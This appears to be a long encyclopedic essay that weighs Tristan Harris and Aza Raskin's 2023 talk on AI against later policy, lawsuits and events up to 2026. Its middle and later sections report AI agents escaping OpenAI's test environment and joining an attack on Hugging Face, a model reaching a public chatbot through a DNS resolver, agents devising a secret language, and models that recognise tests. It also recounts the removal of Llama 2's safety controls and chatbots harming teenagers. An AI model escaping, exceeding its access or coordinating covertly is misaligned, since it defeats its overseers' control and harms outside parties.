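Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo proposed a simpler explanation that spring in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, its chance of getting all five right is *p*⁵. As *p* rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3 per cent to 17 to 59, so steady improvement can look like a sudden jump on a graph. When the three researchers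 gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the jumps in arithmetic became smooth curves. Raskin therefore made the process sound more mysterious than it was. The practical worry remains, because users need the whole answer to be right, and developers may still not know in advance when a model will reach that point.

The claim about chemistry was weaker. Harris said the models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". He was probably referring to a preprint by Kevin Jablonka and colleagues from early 2023, in which GPT-3 often matched or beat specialised programs at predicting chemical properties from small amounts of data. But the chemists had first trained it on examples of each task, so it was not self-taught. Harris added that ChatGPT's release had given over 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from hardware-shop supplies. He offered no evidence that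 a chatbot could get an amateur through the difficult steps. The underlying concern was early but had some basis. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as a precaution.

Raskin's prediction that 2024 would be "the last human election" has fared worst. He meant that people would still run for office, but whoever had more computing power would win, by using AI to write and test messages and to befriend voters over years. Some people did use AI to deceive voters in 2024. In January, New Hampshire residents received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the primary. But when Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes from that year, they found that half were not meant to deceive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to produce without AI. There is no good evidence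 that computing power has decided a national election since. A defender could say the question is still open because the next American presidential election is in 2028, but Raskin did not present it as an open question.

Raskin was closer to the truth about persuasion. He imagined "AlphaPersuade", a system that would practise against itself, as the Go program AlphaGo had, until it was more persuasive than any known human. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to 19 language models about political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which Harris and Raskin had stressed, helped much less. The models persuaded people mainly by making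 many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The experiment did not compare the models with the best human campaigners, so it supports the direction of Raskin's claim but does not show that AI is superhuman at persuasion.

His claim that "AI makes stronger AI" has held up best. In 2023 he could point to models that generated some of their own training data and to one that made other people's code run faster. Two years later, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had made a calculation used to train Gemini 23 per cent faster, cutting total training time by 1 per cent. OpenAI now has an "RSI Preparedness Lead", as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build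 more capable successors.

Raskin was also right about automated hacking. He had pasted code from an email server into a GPT model and received a working script to exploit the server's weaknesses. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

### Slower releases and the 2026 training pauses

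By then some of OpenAI's models had attacked other organisations without permission. In July 2026, thousands of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company then halted some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned runs on hold for longer.

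On 20 September an unreleased research model gained limited internet access. Kahn writes that during a test of its ability to search for information, the model found a way to query a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

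Harris and Raskin's main request concerned only public release. A company could have done everything they asked about releases and still had both incidents, since the escapes happened during testing. Harris had told the audience that American companies could keep researching as fast as possible, as long as they deployed less. Customer checks would not have helped, because no customer was involved. Liability might have encouraged more care, but Raskin had described it for models that a company releases or lets leak, so it would have to be extended to models that break out during testing.

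Slower releases might have helped indirectly by reducing the pressure to train the next model quickly. They might also have kept powerful models inside the companies for longer, where fewer outsiders could examine them. The gap in the proposal is understandable for March 2023, when most people knew language models as chatbots that answered questions. But the survey question behind Harris's opening statistic was about losing control of AI, which can happen before a company releases anything.

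OpenAI's own policies have since gone further. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 requires safeguards during the development of any model that reaches the highest risk level, whether or not the company plans to release it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

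The talk's account of the race has held up better than its proposed remedy. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading developers, supported by governments, so that safety keeps pace with capabilities. Harris had said that no company could stop the race on its own. OpenAI did stop training unilaterally in September, but the pause lasted only 11 days and did not bind its rivals.

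OpenAI attributed both pauses to its own security failures, and there is no sign that Harris's advocacy influenced either one. His talk had more than 1.6 million views on YouTube by 11 May 2023, but no leading developer is known to have slowed its releases because of it. The talk had more effect on public officials than on the companies.

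## Policy, lawsuits and film after the talk, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023, thirteen days after the talk, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Harris signed it, taking a stronger position than he had in the talk, where he said research could continue. No leading laboratory stopped training, but politicians wanted to hear from Harris.

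### Access to officials

President Biden and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, met Harris and several other experts in San Francisco on 20 June. In October Biden signed an executive order that made developers of the largest new models report their safety tests to the government. Harris had wanted developers to prove a system safe before releasing it, but under the order a company could report worrying results and still release the model. Biden had many other advisers on AI, and nobody can separate Harris's influence on the order from theirs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

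In September 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, invited Harris to a closed meeting with more than 60 senators and the heads of the largest technology companies. The Washington Post reported an exchange there between Harris and Mark Zuckerberg about Llama 2, a model Meta had released for anyone to download. Harris said his group had removed its safety controls in a few hours with only $800, and that the altered model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such information online.

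Harris was right about the controls. Within two months, researchers at Palisade Research reported removing them from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200. But Zuckerberg's reply raised the separate question of whether the model gave an attacker anything that a search engine did not. RAND, a research organisation, had teams plan imaginary biological attacks, and reported in January 2024 that those with a language model did no better than those with only the internet. That supports Zuckerberg's answer for the models of the time, but the answer gets weaker as models improve, because a company cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

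Schumer's group published its recommendations in May 2024. The most prominent was to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. Congress passed no general AI safety law.

The Center for Humane Technology has also claimed influence over an executive order that Newsom signed in September 2023. The claim is plausible, since Newsom had heard Harris in June, but he had plenty of other reasons to act as governor of the state where most leading AI companies are based. In the order, he told state agencies to study the risks of generative AI, write purchasing rules and look for ways to use the technology. None of these measures slowed a release. A year later he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and was much closer to what Harris had asked for.

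The group had this access despite being small. In 2024 it had 17 staff, took in $3.6 million and spent $6.3 million.

### The chatbot lawsuits

The group had more tangible results in court, where its policy staff did most of the work rather than Harris. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents with another legal group, the app's chatbots sent him romantic messages, and when he expressed suicidal thoughts they repeatedly returned to the subject instead of triggering effective safeguards. The suit also names the company's founders and Google, which the lawyers say helped develop and finance the product. The alleged harm is the kind Harris and Raskin had expected from a "race to intimacy".

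The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* describes the center as an expert consultant to Garcia's lawyers, for whom it researched the app's design. A press release from the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law) confirms this. The center is not a party to the case and does not represent Garcia. Its research mattered because her lawyers argued that the app was a defective product and had to explain how its design made it dangerous.

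In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let nearly all the claims proceed, a decision the Center for Humane Technology called a significant precedent. In its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech group FIRE objects that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades, and that the judge gave the First Amendment only "a cursory analysis" before declining to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. Her ruling is a weaker precedent than the Center for Humane Technology suggested, because one trial judge's refusal to dismiss a case does not bind other courts. In January 2026 Character.AI, Google and several families, including Garcia's, told the courts that they had agreed to settle, so an appeal court is unlikely to use this case to decide whether FIRE is right.

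Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Tech Justice Law Project's *Ensuring AI Safety* attributes the new age limit to the group's original lawsuit, investigations by state attorneys general and further cases. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Garcia's suit had generated much of that attention, so the Center for Humane Technology can claim a small part in a change that affected many teenagers. Whether those teenagers are safer is less clear, since they can turn to other chatbots.

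The same month, Newsom signed SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, which Garcia had supported. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children.

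The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he misused the product and got around its safeguards. It introduced parental controls a month after the suit. Tech Justice Law is among the parents' lawyers, but the Center for Humane Technology's role is less clear than in Garcia's case.

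Many more families have sued since. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new cases against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows that the families still don't know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

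### *The AI Doc* and public opinion

Harris meanwhile kept trying to persuade the public, and in an April 2025 TED talk he described a "narrow path" between two bad futures. If developers give powerful AI to everyone, he argued, society will face more deepfakes, hacking and biological threats than it can handle. If a few companies or governments keep it for themselves, he said, they will gain wealth and power that nobody can check. He wanted anyone who held such power to bear a matching responsibility.

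A remedy for one danger can make the other worse. Licensing the strongest models, for example, would make misuse harder but would also leave fewer people in control of those models. Harris's specific proposals mostly avoided this problem. They included liability for developers, protection for whistleblowers and limits on companion chatbots for children.

He then appeared in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell that opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026 and later moved to the streaming service Peacock. According to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Roher began the film when he was about to become a father, and interviewed critics as well as leading AI executives and researchers. Viewers could hear from some of the people who run the AI industry, whereas Harris's 2023 talk had relied on unnamed people in it.

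In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Paul Barrett (2026) calls those executives' apocalyptic warnings a misdirection, because the executives present themselves as passive witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. He was responding to their public statements in September 2026 rather than to the film, but his objection applies to any film that relies on the executives.

The Center for Humane Technology used the film to recruit supporters for a campaign called the Human Movement and to promote its AI Roadmap, a set of proposed laws, design standards and social norms. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* lists the seven principles behind both:

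- Companies should build AI safely and transparently.
- They owe the public a duty of care.
- They should design AI for human well-being, and not to imitate people.
- AI should not automate away meaningful work and human dignity.
- Innovation should not come at the expense of rights and freedom.
- Countries should agree on international limits.
- Society should balance the power that AI creates.

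The first two restate what Harris and Raskin asked for in 2023. The group still explains the first as a duty to test products "before they reach billions of people", which leaves the same gap as the 2023 proposals. None of the seven mentions losing control of AI or pausing its training. The omission may be deliberate. The allies listed on the same page range from the Center for AI Safety, which works on extinction risk, to the children's advocates Fairplay and a group of Buddhists, and they can all support a duty of care whether or not they believe AI might kill everyone.

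Surveys do not show whether Harris has changed many minds. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in summer 2023. Harris gave his talk and signed the pause letter during that period, but ChatGPT also became famous then. The figure was 50 per cent in 2025, after two more years of campaigning.

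In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophic risks, so messages like Harris's can have at least a brief effect. Those readers did not become less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which already concerned people more.

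The technology journalist Paris Marx made a common complaint to Goodman (2026), in *Regulation Should Target AI's Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities*, that a mix of science fiction and delusion distracts from the real harms of AI. Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction among ordinary readers, but how people respond to a headline in a survey is a poor guide to how legislators will use their limited time.

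### From slower releases to losing control

Harris and Raskin said in 2023 that their talk was not about an AI apocalypse, but by September 2026 Harris was speaking mostly about that possibility. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Harris discussed it on a celebrity news programme the next day.

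In TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Warns Humanity Is Halfway to Full Takeover* (2026), Harris pointed to about 1,200 AI agents that had organised themselves, created a secret language and set up their own message board. He was apparently referring to the July attack on Hugging Face, which gave him far better evidence of uncontrolled AI than he had in 2023. When the host asked whether AI could get into America's nuclear systems, he called it a real concern and cited war games in which AI models repeatedly chose to launch nuclear weapons. This was weak evidence, because those studies test what a model decides when researchers put it in command of a simulated country, not whether it could break into a real launch system.

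His view of the race has changed too. In TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies* (2026), he said that new evidence had frightened the chief executives and that pressure from the public and Congress could bring them together. In October he told Democracy Now! that the race changes once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs each competitor's fear of losing to another.

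This adds to the argument he had been making since 2013, that a company gains by exploiting users whatever its rivals do. If the winner of the AI race instead lost control of what it had built, winning would be worthless, and each company would rather stop, provided the others stopped too. The companies would still need a way to check on one another, but they would no longer have a reason to cheat.

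The argument works only if the competitors are nearly certain of disaster. A chief executive who puts the risk at 10 per cent, and expects rivals to continue regardless, can still decide to try to stay ahead. Many people at the leading laboratories seem to reason roughly this way.

### Harris and other insiders

Harris left Google in 2015 and has never worked at an AI laboratory. He knows firsthand how a large company designs products to hold attention, but he mostly relays what others have told him or published about AI. Several other insiders have given the public more direct evidence or given up more to speak out.

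Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal research before leaving in 2021, at the risk of legal action, so that outsiders could check her claims against the company's own documents. Two months after The Wall Street Journal began publishing the files, state attorneys general opened an investigation into Instagram. That investigation led to the federal case that Meta settled in August 2026. No similar series of events connects Harris to a change at a company.

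Geoffrey Hinton had scientific standing because his research on neural networks underlies modern AI. He had spent a decade at Google when he resigned in May 2023, aged 75, to speak freely about AI's dangers. He released no documents and said that Google had acted responsibly. He probably gave up little by leaving, but his warning made it hard to dismiss extinction risk as something only outsiders believed in. Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He also backed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it.

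Daniel Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI included forecasting the future of AI. When he left in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which put at risk shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After journalists exposed these agreements, OpenAI stopped enforcing them and he kept his shares. He and other current and former employees then called for a right to warn the public, and in 2025 California gave legal protection to some AI whistleblowers.

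In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave even odds that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Humans would then depend on AI systems to explain what other AI systems were doing. He also told the senators that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had investigated only one of OpenAI's several rogue swarms of agents and had been allowed six days on the premises. He mainly proposed increasing transparency and cutting the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use for AI research and development from about half to perhaps 10 per cent.

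These are more specific than anything in the seven principles, and they suggest a way to address Barrett's suspicion of chief executives. Kokotajlo said that if companies really slow down, their progress towards automated research will visibly slow too.

Coxon, who is 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), he said that models' awareness of being tested was now "just a daily fact" of the work. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares in the company, though he kept his OpenAI shares. He worried that the pressure to race would later make Anthropic cut corners on safety, but he did not claim to have seen it do so.

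He had therefore exposed no wrongdoing, but his post drew more than 115 million views, and colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe. Harris's Oppenheimer story had lacked this kind of evidence, an on-the-record statement from a named person in a responsible job.

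Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action within days. But Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the issue as pressing, and the House had four working days left before the election. A senior Democrat on one committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that extreme predictions usually damage a speaker's credibility. Members of the Trump administration questioned the timing of the warnings, according to FOX News Radio's *A Race To Recklessness?* (2026).

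Coxon was also due to testify to New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of the companies he had criticised. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that one bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of the penalties recovered from AI companies. That would reduce the financial risk of speaking out, but only for people who report a violation, and Coxon had not reported one.

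Timnit Gebru, another former Google employee, left in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models. She told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that AI companies are making "a ploy for regulatory capture" and should instead face liability under existing laws. The Center for Humane Technology's litigation helps families seek that liability, so her criticism does not apply there. Her criticism is stronger against Harris's hope that frightened chief executives will agree to restrain one another, because they could write the terms to suit themselves.

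Employees who stay know the most about current models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who describe unreleased models that are difficult or impossible to control in tests. Many employees no longer think these models can be released safely. Some want the companies to keep future models for internal use, while others want them to stop training new ones. Several fear that executives will put profit first.

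Readers cannot check most of this, because the sources are anonymous and the models are secret. Still, accounts from two dozen people are harder to dismiss than an account from one. The companies also did not deny there was a problem. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.
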